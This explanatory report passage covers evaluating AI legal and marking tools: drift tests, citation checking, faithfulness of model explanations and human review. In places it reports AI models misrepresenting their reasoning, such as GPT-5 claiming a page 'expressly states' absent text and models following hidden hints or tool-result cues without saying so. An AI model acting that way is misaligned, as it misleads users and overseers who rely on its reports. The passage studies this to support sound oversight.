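Each term is an average over pairs of answers. Suppose a firm asks a yes-or-no question ten times in January and gets nine yeses, then asks it ten times in March and gets three. If matching answers score 1 for similarity and different answers score 0, the average similarity is 0.80 within January, 0.53 within March and 0.34 between the months. The distance is 0.80 + 0.53 − 2 × 0.34 = 0.65. If nothing had changed, it would be close to zero on average.

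To see whether chance could explain the result, the firm randomly splits all twenty answers into two groups of ten and recalculates the distance, repeating this thousands of times. About 2 per cent of the random splits give a distance of 0.65 or more, so the model or something else in the product has probably changed.

For longer answers, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two texts match. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, their test had a median 77 per cent chance of detecting alterations such as less precise weights. In summer 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per check, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

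These tests used direct access to models, but a legal research product's answers can also change because the vendor has added a new judgment to the search collection. The fixed prompts should therefore include some tasks that need no search, such as continuing a set paragraph. If the firm detects a change, it should repeat its accuracy test to find out whether the product has got worse. A monthly test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so the firm should rerun the test after a positive result before complaining to the vendor.

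Cheaper methods exist for anyone who can reach the model directly. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts to which a model is almost equally likely to respond with either of two first words, since even a tiny change to the model shifts those odds noticeably. They monitored 53 services for 23 days with up to five such prompts each and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public release notes confirmed one of them, a switch to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per service per year. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that compares token probabilities, but few vendors' products are likely to show them.

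A company that sends only some requests to a cheaper model is harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) found that two earlier tests, including an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' method, had no chance of detecting a swap affecting 10 per cent of requests when they used 200 requests. The paper's own method had at least a 69 per cent chance in 13 of 16 settings, but it needs the weights of the advertised model, so it works only for models that anyone can download. For closed models, buyers have to rely mainly on contract terms and logs.

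### What a small school or firm could ask for first

A small buyer can't negotiate everything, so it should start with what costs the vendor little and would be hard to get later. A reasonable order would be:

1. The exact model version, the company that hosts it, and written notice of changes. An email can settle the first two, and without them the buyer can't tell which test results still apply.
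2. Written permission to test the product and publish the results, with a trial period before payment. Fifty of the buyer's own questions won't give a precise error rate, but they will expose a product that is wrong a fifth of the time.
3. Logs that the buyer can export, kept for at least as long as clients or students can complain.
4. A list of what the product searches, with the date of the last update, and a promise not to train on the buyer's documents.
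5. The vendor's own test results, including the questions or a sample of them, along with known failures and past incidents.
6. Any outside audit in full, including the criteria and the auditor's access.

If a vendor refuses the first three, the buyer should probably choose another vendor, because the buyer would have no dependable way to check the product after signing. Refusing the fifth or sixth is less serious if the buyer can run its own tests. A single school is unlikely to get access to a model's weights and couldn't do much with them. A group of schools or an awarding body could pay for one audit with deeper access and share the report, if the contract lets them publish it.

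## Checking citations before a legal document is filed

Somebody has to check each citation in a draft before filing, to confirm that the case exists and that the court held what it is cited for. Contract terms and audit reports cannot establish this for a particular draft.

Courts keep finding documents that nobody checked properly. The legal scholar Damien Charlotin records them in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. When Demir consulted it on 19 October 2026, it listed 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of these, a document cited a real authority for a claim it does not support.

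These are detected cases only. Charlotin generally includes a matter only if a court or tribunal found, or implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material, so errors that nobody noticed are missing from the database. Opposing lawyers can miss them too. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) describes a California appeal, *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which the opposing lawyers apparently learned of the invented citations only when the court raised them. The count also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings were written with AI. Some of the growth may come from judges checking more carefully. Misused real cases are harder to spot than invented ones, so the figure of 933 is probably the more serious undercount.

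### Five errors and what settles each

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts citation errors into five types, based on real court filings. They are listed here roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

| Error | What settles it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A database of judgments | A database lookup, then a clerk if it finds nothing |
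| The name and the reference belong to different cases | The same database entry | A database lookup or a clerk |
| The page is wrong | A copy with the official page numbers | A clerk for a quotation, a lawyer for anything else |
| The quotation is altered | The full text of the judgment | A text search or a clerk |
| The case does not support the proposition | The judgment, read in context | A lawyer |

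A litigant in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not correspond to any case. A lookup can expose this in a minute, but a failed lookup doesn't prove that a case was invented. Liu and colleagues looked up 27,949 citations from American appeal briefs in CourtListener, a free database, and found no match for 2,854 of them, mostly because those citations used the private numbering of the commercial services Westlaw and Lexis. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) therefore records a legal citation that CourtListener can't match as unverifiable rather than fabricated. A clerk can do the same, then try a second database and the court's own records before anyone calls the case an invention.

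A search can also return the name of a case that never existed, because courts name invented cases when they condemn them. (UNC Law Library discusses how legal databases represent such citations.) The clerk therefore needs to open the cited judgment itself.

Checking a citation is easier in some countries than in others. Canada has a free database, CanLII, with nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001, and one Canadian tribunal described the check as "a simple search on CanLII". In the United States, commercial providers can charge up to $100 for a search. This cost is hardest on people without a lawyer, who may have no other way to confirm the citations a chatbot gave them.

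A check that looks up only the reference will miss a citation that pairs a real reference with the wrong case name. For example, one of the ChatGPT models that Liu and colleagues tested cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but that reference belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* People make smaller mistakes of this kind. The automatic checkers in the same study found more than ten errors in briefs filed before ChatGPT existed, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*.

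Checking a page reference requires a copy with the official page numbers, which free databases often lack. If the document quotes the page, a clerk can check whether the words appear there. If it only paraphrases, a lawyer has to read the page and decide whether it supports the paraphrase. Recent English judgments have numbered paragraphs, so references to them are easier to check.

A text search is enough to check most quotations, without a language model. It will also flag harmless differences, such as an omitted hyphen or a bracketed capital letter, which a clerk can clear. A lawyer needs to judge whether a change in wording matters, since replacing "may" with "must" can turn a permission into a requirement.

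The last check, whether the case supports the point it is cited for, takes the most skill. In a Pennsylvania defamation case, a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that a claimant must show the precise defamatory words and where they came from. The case exists, but the court did not discuss that point. Someone has to read the judgment to discover this, and also has to notice whether a helpful sentence is the court's own view, a summary of the losing side's argument or part of a dissent.

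Checking only whether a cited law exists can miss nearly all bad references. Manrique and colleagues classified 5,140 references to Colombian laws in answers from 15 models. They found that 1.6 per cent pointed to a law that does not exist and 45.2 per cent pointed to a real law that did not support the claim, so checking for existence would have caught about 3 per cent of the bad references. The best model, GPT-5.4, got 90.3 per cent of its references right.

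### Real, accurate and still the wrong authority

A citation can pass all five checks and still be useless to the court. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose a wider standard called legal warrant. A source warrants a claim if it exists, supports the claim, applies in the legal setting, is current for the relevant date and has the status the document gives it. The setting includes the jurisdiction, the court and the stage of the case, so a citation that is sound in one document can be wrong in another.

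| What to check | Example of a failure | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | A Scottish sheriff court's ruling cited as binding in England | The court named on the judgment |
| Date | A statute quoted in a version that was not yet in force | The statute as it stood on the relevant date |
| Later treatment | A case that a higher court has overruled | A citator, a service that lists later decisions on a case |
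| Status | A dissent presented as the court's decision | The judgment itself |
| Stage of the case | The test for a trial applied to an appeal | The rules of procedure |

A clerk can collect most of this information, but a lawyer has to decide what follows from it. CourtListener does not show whether a case is still good law, so someone who relies on it alone can't complete the third check.

A legal argument can be warranted even if the court rejects it. A lawyer may ask a court to extend or change the law, provided the document states the current law accurately, presents the proposed change as an argument and discloses authority against it.

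*NitiBench+* (2026) tested how much models' answers depend on which version of the law they are given. It turned 1,670 Thai court decisions into legal questions. In 71 per cent of the decisions, the court had relied on at least one provision that was later amended or repealed, or had already been repealed. The researchers gave 13 freely downloadable models the provisions each court had used, either as they stood on the date of the decision or in the current version. The current text lowered the models' average score by 0.45 on a ten-point scale where an amendment had changed the rule that mattered, but did not change the score where only the wording had changed.

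The 1941 text of section 116 of Thailand's Bankruptcy Act protected good-faith buyers against two earlier sections of the Act, while the 1999 text protects them against only one. The section number is the same in both versions, so a checker that compares only section numbers would approve a citation to either.

### How often models invent citations

Liu and colleagues at Princeton University gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each model had been the default for free users. The researchers based the requests on real filings that had contained invented citations. In one example, a woman objects to a recommendation that she pay court fees. They then looked up more than 8,000 citations in CourtListener and Westlaw, and counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference.

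The rate fell from around 25 per cent for the early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23 per cent for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1. Random variation is unlikely to explain the rise (p = 0.001). Nor does newer models' tendency to cite less famous cases, which are harder to verify, because the GPT-4o models cited the most obscure cases and had the lowest rate.

Newer models also put more citations in each document. If errors were independent, a document with 20 citations would have a 22 per cent chance of containing at least one invented or mismatched case at GPT-4o's error rate, and a 74 per cent chance at GPT-5.1's. Errors tend to cluster, so the real chances are probably lower, but the count left out altered quotations and unsupported propositions.

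GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, and the best evidence on late-2026 models concerns citations of statutes, not cases. *NitiBench+* tested 33 models, without a search tool, on questions based on 500 of the Thai decisions and checked every section they cited.

| Model | Share of cited sections that do not exist |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 6,157 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 of 4,940 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 3 of 3,995 |
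| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.2% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal | 11.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 53.0% |

The strongest models have almost stopped inventing statutes, at least in this test. But GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, which had extra training for legal work, still invented one section in nine.

These rates probably don't apply to case law. A model that guesses a section number in a code of a thousand sections will usually pick one that exists, whereas a guessed volume and page number will rarely match the right case name. Nobody appears to have repeated the Princeton drafting test on the models of late 2026.

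### What automatic checkers catch

For their second experiment, Liu and colleagues built a set of 1,300 short texts. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before language models could have written them, and planted errors of the five types in half. The other 300 were language models' statements of what a case had decided, which the researchers checked by hand. They tested the checkers on 390 of the 1,300. Five models could search the web and CourtListener, open judgments and take up to 30 steps per text. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, running Claude Opus 4.8 with similar tools.

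| Planted error | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% | 94% |
| Name and reference do not match | 100% | 84% |
| Wrong page | 53% | 4% |
| Altered quotation | 95% | 72% |
| Unsupported proposition | 83% | 66% |

The 100 per cent scores are less certain than they look. The percentages imply that the test texts contained only 31 invented citations, so GPT-5's true miss rate for such citations could be nearly 10 per cent. The invented citations were also easy to recognise because they used law report series that do not exist, whereas a model drafting a brief would more often invent a case in a real series.

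The checkers had trouble with pages partly because about a fifth of the judgments they retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. They were also limited by the number of steps they could take. GPT-5 used up its 30 steps on 29.5 per cent of the texts, although the median text had only two citations. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations.

#### With the judgment in front of the model

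Verma gave 14 model configurations a passage from an American court opinion or brief, together with the page it cited, so the models did not have to search for the source. They had to say whether the page supported the passage. When Verma substituted an unrelated case, the models caught 93 to 100 per cent of the errors. When Verma changed only the page number, so that the models saw the wrong page of the right case, they caught 37 to 61 per cent in court opinions and 52 to 83 per cent in briefs.

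One passage quoted a ruling on a Trump casino as saying that statements "must be analyzed in context", but the page GPT-5 received was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported it with a quotation that was not on the page. For about two-thirds of the wrong pages it missed, GPT-5 claimed that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that was not there.

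Verma then told the models to check that quoted words appeared on the page. They caught more wrong pages, but most of them also rejected noticeably more sound citations. In court opinions, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 36 per cent of sound citations, up from 12 per cent. Some of the apparent misses may not be mistakes, because a different page can support the same point. Legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels 84 to 88 per cent of the time.

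Models seem to be worse at detecting that a judgment does not address a claim than that it contradicts one. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven models the full text of recent New York decisions and 3,396 short claims about them. On average, the models accepted 4.3 per cent of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4 per cent of those it did not address. They were also weaker at detecting when a dissenting judge's view was presented as the court's. The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled 97 per cent of the claims correctly, but the researchers had also used it to build the test, which may have raised its score.

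Another checker did well on a narrower task. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model drafts a legal answer and a separate run of the same model compares each statement with the passage it cites. On 148 statements judged by two people with legal training, the checker caught 88 per cent of those with weak support, and 80 per cent of its flags were right. Its finer labels, such as "partial" and "miscited", agreed only weakly with those the two people gave, so a lawyer could treat a flag as a reason to read the passage but shouldn't rely on the label.

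### When most citations are sound

Recall is the share of real errors that a checker flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. In the Princeton test, GPT-5 with search tools had a recall of 84.4 per cent and an F1 score of 55.0 per cent. The F1 score combines the two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The result lies closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would, so high recall can't make up for very low precision. Solving for precision gives

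precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41

About six in ten of GPT-5's flags were therefore false alarms. Claude Code flagged much less, with a precision of 76.1 per cent, a recall of 62.8 per cent and an F1 score of 68.8 per cent.

Both precision figures depend on how many errors the researchers planted. In the full set, 1,107 of 4,499 citations were bad. At that rate, 1,000 citations would include 246 bad ones. GPT-5 would flag 208 of them, but at 41 per cent precision it would also wrongly flag about 300 of the 754 sound citations, or 40 per cent.

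Suppose instead that only 6.57 per cent of citations are bad, as in GPT-5.1's drafts. Now 1,000 citations include 66 bad ones. If GPT-5's recall and its false alarm rate stay the same, it flags 56 of the 66, along with 373 of the 934 sound ones. Its precision falls to

56 / (56 + 373) ≈ 13 per cent

| Share of citations that are bad | Precision of GPT-5 | Precision of Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, as in the test set | 41% | 76% |
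| 15% | 27% | 63% |
| 6.57%, as in GPT-5.1's drafts | 13% | 41% |
| 1.23%, as in the best GPT-4o drafts | 3% | 11% |

This calculation is approximate. Liu and colleagues scored flagged passages, not whole citations, and a checker can separately flag the reference, quotation and proposition of one sound citation, so the share of sound citations with at least one false alarm may be below 40 per cent. The 6.57 per cent figure also covers only invented and mismatched cases. The full share of bad citations in those drafts was probably higher, which would raise the precision. Newer models may raise false alarms less often. But with any checker, precision falls as drafts improve, and a lawyer who has just dismissed six false alarms may not check the seventh flag carefully.

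### Dividing the work

A database lookup can replace a person for the first two checks when it finds the case and the names match, leaving a clerk to look only at the citations it could not match. A text search can do the same for quotations, and for page references that come with a quotation, if the firm has a copy with page numbers. These tools give the same result every time and leave a record of what they found. A language model is useful for picking citations out of the draft and for searching further when the first lookup fails. Liu and colleagues found that, of 132 real cases missing from CourtListener, GPT-5 confirmed 40 through other sources but wrongly flagged another 33.

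For unsupported propositions and the wider questions of warrant, a checker can only help a lawyer decide what to read first. In the example of 1,000 citations, a lawyer who read the 429 that GPT-5 flagged would find 56 of the 66 errors, twice as many as in 429 chosen at random, and miss 10. A lawyer who read the roughly 101 that Claude Code flagged would find 41 and miss 25. If the 1,000 citations came from 50 documents, those 25 errors could affect up to half of the documents.

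Adding a second model helps decide which citations a person should read first. In the test of picking the holding that a court was citing, Demir also tried accepting Gemini 3.8 Flash's answer only if a much cheaper model gave the same one. Wrong citations fell from 18.4 to 9.4 per cent of items, while the share sent to a person even though the right holding was on the list rose from 3.0 to 12.7 per cent. The extra checking is well worth it to avoid a wrong citation in a filing, but a 9.4 per cent error rate is still far too high for a document that nobody else will read.

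A lawyer still has to read every authority the argument depends on, including those that passed the checks. If each one takes 15 minutes, a document with 20 citations takes five hours. Models now tend to supply more unnecessary citations than they used to, so a firm can reduce the work by removing them.

The firm can also require its checker to copy the sentence that supports each proposition. A text search will then show whether that sentence is in the judgment. Such a search would have exposed the quotation that GPT-5 supplied in the casino case. If the sentence is there, the lawyer can read the text around it to see whether the court was stating its own view.

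## Whether a model's own explanation can be relied on

A citation check can show that a case supports the sentence citing it, but not that the case influenced the model's conclusion. Language models usually give reasons with their answers, and many first write out their reasoning in what researchers call a chain of thought. A reader can treat this text as a report of what caused the answer or as an argument to check on its merits.

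An explanation can be wrong about how the model reached its answer and still be a good argument. Suppose a trainee at a law firm asks about a deposit and adds, "I think the tenant should get it back." The product's memo reaches the same conclusion, relying on a case that exists, is good law and supports the point. The firm then removes the case from the search collection, and the conclusion stays the same in all ten runs. When the firm reverses the trainee's remark, the conclusion reverses too. The remark influenced the answer and the case apparently did not, but a lawyer who has checked the memo's argument can still use it.

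A model's comment on an essay can justify the mark without describing how the model arrived at it. Suppose a model gives an essay 12 marks out of 20 and comments that the second half has no evidence. An experienced examiner agrees with both the mark and the comment. But when the exam body adds good evidence to the second half, the mark stays at 12, and when it pads the original with empty sentences, the mark rises to 15.

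Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates two conditions for this. The reasoning must contain enough information to support the answer, and the model must have used that information. A reader can judge the first condition from the text, but testing the second requires an experiment.

### Replacing the legal authority

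*Cited but Not Consulted* (October 2026) describes such an experiment. The researchers gave models the facts of real cases and asked, for example, whether a state had violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The models had to reason in writing, name the authority they relied on and end with a verdict. The researchers then asked about the same facts under Article 3, which prohibits torture. If prison staff had read a detainee's medical letters, for instance, a model that applied each article should find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3.

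The tests covered seven models that anyone can download, with 8 to 70 billion weights: two versions of Qwen3, three of Llama, one of Gemma 3, and a reconstruction of Legal-Δ, which its developers trained for legal reasoning. None is close to the strongest models now on sale. When told to name the governing authority, the models named the right one in 67 to 100 per cent of answers, but their verdicts depended on that authority much less consistently.

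| Task | What the researchers replaced | Verdict changed, all cases | Verdict changed where the right answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases | Article 8 with Article 3 | 31–59% | 21–53% |
| US Supreme Court opinions | One subject area with another | 30–77% | 33–67% |
| Confidentiality agreements | One contractual obligation with another | 43–50% | 50–67% |
| Choosing a US court's holding | The precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe" | 0–22% | Does not apply |

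In the third column, a perfect model's figure for the confidentiality agreements would be only 40 per cent, because the right answers differed in 12 of the 30 cases. The models changed their verdicts slightly more often than that. The last column is better evidence, because a model that applied both authorities correctly would score 100 per cent, and no model scored above 67.

A low score in that column could mean that a model consulted the authority but misapplied it. If a model is right on 75 per cent of questions and its errors are independent, it will change its verdict in 0.75² + 0.25², or about 63 per cent, of these cases, which is close to the results for confidentiality agreements. The human rights results are harder to explain this way. Qwen3-8B was right on 89 per cent of the Article 8 questions it answered. Similar accuracy on both articles would imply changes in about 80 per cent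 of cases, but it changed its verdict in only 48 per cent. All these figures are rough because there were only about 30 cases per model.

As a control, the researchers reworded the human rights question without changing the article. This changed 14 to 23 per cent of verdicts, and for every model it changed fewer than the swap did. A second control used a placeholder authority with no legal standing, which changed 10 to 52 per cent of verdicts. For both Qwen3 models on the human rights cases, the placeholder changed more verdicts than the real article did. These changes may not be noise, since withdrawing a finding of violation would be the right response to an authority with no legal standing. The paper does not resolve this problem.

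The "Doe v. Roe" result is the weakest evidence of unfaithful reasoning because the rest of the excerpt stayed in place and may have contained enough information to identify the holding without the case name.

The researchers needed downloadable models because they also read each model's internal values after every sentence to estimate when it had settled on a verdict. No model settled before naming the authority, but the prompt required the models to name it and they usually did so in their first sentence, so little can be learned from the timing. The percentages in the table come from comparing only the final written verdicts.

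Citations also revealed little about what decided the case in a test of an older commercial model, GPT-4o. In *Judge AI*, the model ruled on a war crimes appeal and mentioned precedent in 99 per cent of its written reasons. Changing the precedent changed its rulings. When the researchers then told it to take sympathy for the defendant into account, changing the precedent no longer affected its rulings, but it still mentioned precedent in 89 per cent of its reasons.

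### Running the swap from outside

A firm can run the same kind of swap without access to the model's internals by comparing the model's conclusions. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) did this with a case about a road accident in one US state involving two people who lived in another. One state capped damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, and the other had no cap. A Wyoming court had to apply the law of the place of the accident, while a South Dakota court would normally apply the law of the shared home state. Moving the case between the courts should therefore change the result.

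GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law every time. GPT-4.1 always chose the law of the shared home state, wherever the court sat, so it was right half the time even though the court's own rule did not affect its answer. This contrast suggests that the failures of small or older models may not carry over to newer ones. But the test covered only one legal problem, and the models were given all the relevant law.

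A firm would start with past questions whose answers depend on one authority. For each, a lawyer finds a real alternative that leads to the opposite result on the same facts, such as the rule in another jurisdiction. An invented authority is riskier because the product may correctly answer that it isn't the law. The firm asks each question with the original authority and with the alternative, using the same repeats and rewording baseline as in its consistency test, and records only the conclusions. If the product runs its own searches, the firm also needs to check that they returned the authority being tested.

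If the conclusion stays the same on a question where it should have reversed, at least one of the two answers is wrong, and the test provides no evidence that the named authority affected the conclusion. The test also doesn't show what did affect it, which might have been the trainee's wording or a rule the product learned in training. If both authorities lead to the same result, the firm learns nothing from an unchanged conclusion. If none of 20 conclusions changes, the true share that would change could still be about 15 per cent.

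A changed conclusion shows that the authority mattered, but not that the model used it in the way the memo describes.

### How often written reasons match behaviour

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a broader test that also needs only outputs. If an explanation is faithful, it should help a reader predict what the model will do in a similar case. They collected answers and explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on yes-or-no questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different question, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

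gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain from explanations is measured as a share of the possible improvement in accuracy, so a rise from 70 to 80 per cent is a gain of 33 per cent (0.10/0.30). The measured gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, which suggests that a model's own explanation contains some information about how it decides.

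But between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 was asked to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose to let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue again.

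Other researchers plant a hint in the question and check whether the model's explanation mentions following it, with widely varying results. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a hint made small models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose the wrong answer it named. Three of the four models credited the hint in under 2 per cent of their explanations, and the fourth in 6.4 per cent. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Across eleven models and several kinds of hint, the rate of following a hint without mentioning it never exceeded 30 per cent, even where the model could have used the hint without writing anything down.

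The difficulty of the task may explain part of the difference. According to a short review in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. At other times, a model can keep writing long after its answer is fixed. On this evidence, a long calculation of damages deserves more trust as an account of how the model reached its answer than three sentences justifying an essay mark.

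The source of the influence also matters. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 downloadable models with cues about what a user preferred. All 15 were more likely to follow a cue without acknowledging it when it came from a tool's results than when the user stated it. Research products often receive retrieved documents in much the same way, so a slanted document might influence a memo without being mentioned in the stated reasons.

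A model's explanation of its decisions can sound confident and still be wrong. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained small models to decide by one rule and explain their decisions with another that shared none of its factors. Tools that examine a model's internals improved predictions of these models' decisions by 3 to 5 percentage points at best. Because the researchers created the mismatch deliberately, the experiment can't show how often it arises on its own.

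Williamson's paper for Ofqual applies the same caution to marking, because software that explains a marking model is often a separate model and can be wrong about what caused a mark. Williamson also cites Naismith and colleagues (2023), who warn that GPT-4's written rationales may be after-the-fact justifications for marks based on biased features. Examiners can still compare a rationale with the mark scheme to check whether the stated reasons would justify the mark, but this doesn't show whether those reasons produced it.

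### When a justification is enough

People also give incomplete accounts of their own decisions. In the experiment that *Judge AI* repeated with GPT-4o, 31 US federal judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of an unsympathetic defendant than of a sympathetic one, though sympathy was legally irrelevant. None mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Three wrote reasons that supported the opposite of their verdict, though the judges had only an hour to decide the case.

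Zerilli and colleagues (2019), whom Williamson cites, argue that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard of transparency. Judges must give legal reasons for their decisions, but they aren't expected to recount the mental events behind them. The losing party can examine those reasons, and an appeal court can reject them. On this view, a model meets the legal standard for judges if its reasons hold up under the same examination.

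For the tenancy memo, this is largely right. A lawyer can read the authorities, test the argument and reach the conclusion independently, so what caused the model to write the memo matters little to the client. Written reasons also save time. If the product answers only "yes, 30 days", the lawyer has to research the deadline from scratch, but if it gives a rule as its basis, the lawyer may see at once that the rule belongs to a different kind of appeal. Even an unfaithful explanation can expose an error this way.

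The reply is weaker when good reasons could support more than one result. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, for example, collected answers that were soundly argued but contradicted each other. A comment on an essay such as "uses some evidence but does not develop it" could fit a mark of 12 or 14, so even an accurate comment can't show which mark was right.

An accurate explanation does not settle a complaint about what caused a decision. Suppose two essays are equally good and the model gives one 12 and the other 14, with a fair comment on each. The candidate with 12 suspects that the model marks down her dialect. Her comment may be accurate and still not answer her, because the other candidate lost fewer marks for the same weaknesses. To answer her, the exam body would need the dialect and group checks that it uses to test the model for bias. Courts also care about causes in such cases, since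 a decision by a judge who had taken a bribe would not stand even if the judgment were well reasoned.

Adams (2023) rejects the comparison between opaque people and opaque AI. People can often make sense of a human decision through shared social norms, even when the decision-maker explains it badly. For example, an examiner has some idea of how a colleague trained on the same mark scheme is likely to go wrong. We may learn little about a model's next decision from the principle it states, as GPT-5.2's choice between the men and the women shows.

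Ofqual writes that "we must be able to understand how marks are determined", and a plausible comment on the essay is not enough to meet that requirement. In an appeal, the examiner should mark the essay again before reading the model's comment, to avoid being swayed. The comment may then help the examiner find a factual error, such as a claim that the essay has no counter-argument when there is one on the third page. If the exam body sends the candidate reasons for the final mark, they should be the examiner's own.

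## Human review and monitoring in daily use

Institutions usually respond to doubts about a model's output by promising that a person will check it. This check is useful only to the extent that the person catches faulty outputs. An institution can measure the share caught, just as it can measure a product's error rate.

In 2026 the New York courts adopted a policy with an optional rule requiring people to "carefully review" filings they prepare with AI. *From Process to Evidence* points out that existing studies of legal AI don't measure how likely a reviewer is to catch its errors. Requiring review doesn't guarantee that errors are caught. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer filed documents containing hallucinations even though the law firm's policy required independent verification of AI output. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a case in which neither the filing lawyer nor the trial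 court caught invented authorities, and the court relied on them in an order that an appeal court later vacated.

### How much reviewers miss

In the largest recent experiment, reported in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos gave 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a deliberately wrong mark of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had given the mark, and the others that an AI system had. The teachers could work out the fair mark from a list showing which of the five answers were right. The fair mark was 8 in one version of the exercise and 2 in the other.

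When the mark was three points too low, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up 1.38 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.58 points for those who thought an AI had given it. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.30 points, or 22 per cent. The unadjusted increase was 14 per cent. When the mark was too high, the label made no detectable difference.

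For an exam body, the size of the remaining error may matter more than the label. Both groups of teachers gave marks that were still about half as far from the fair mark as the original wrong mark, even though the information they needed was on the page. A rule requiring human marking gives candidates little protection if the human mostly adjusts the model's mark. However, each teacher reviewed only one exercise in a survey, and no real pupil was affected. Examiners might be more careful or more tired.

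Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers read strictness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is weaker, since teachers rated the AI's ability only after changing the mark, and on average they rated it below a colleague's. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* stresses that younger, better-qualified and more technologically confident teachers deferred most to harsh AI marks. In the paper, Goulas and colleagues urge caution about these comparisons because some confidence intervals overlap.

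Law students did better with a tool designed to make checking easy. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied Los Angeles debt cases in which the defendant had not responded, in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. Court staff have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. The court had rejected none of the 92 requests in a sample, although the researchers found six with defects that should have prevented judgment.

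Worledge and colleagues gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and up to ten minutes per case. A randomly chosen group also saw recommendations from an assistant built on GPT-4.1, with the supporting quotations highlighted in the case file. Across all the requirements, the published figures imply that unaided students found 67 of 89 defects (75 per cent) and assisted students found 75 (84 per cent), a difference that could be due to chance. The rise of 5.3 percentage points in overall accuracy is better established. Assisted students were also 26 per cent faster. The researchers report that these students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted a few on points that unaided students got right.

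For journalism, there is only indirect evidence of how well human review catches errors. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) checked 100 published articles that a detector had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. It found a hallucinated claim in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. Whatever checks the newspapers made did not stop those errors. But the number of errors in the drafts is unknown, so the study can't show what share of them the checks caught.

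Results of human review in medicine vary widely. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. *One note in three* (2026) cites a vendor's preprint in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2 per cent of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer reported errors in 24.4 per cent of the same notes. Some of the automated reports may be wrong, but false sentences from a language model are also usually harder to notice than misheard words, which often look odd on the page.

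Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) found misleading summaries harder to detect than obvious citation errors. Omissions are even harder to detect because nothing in the text shows what is missing. *From Process to Evidence* argues that the only way to find a missing authority is to redo the research.

### Planting known errors

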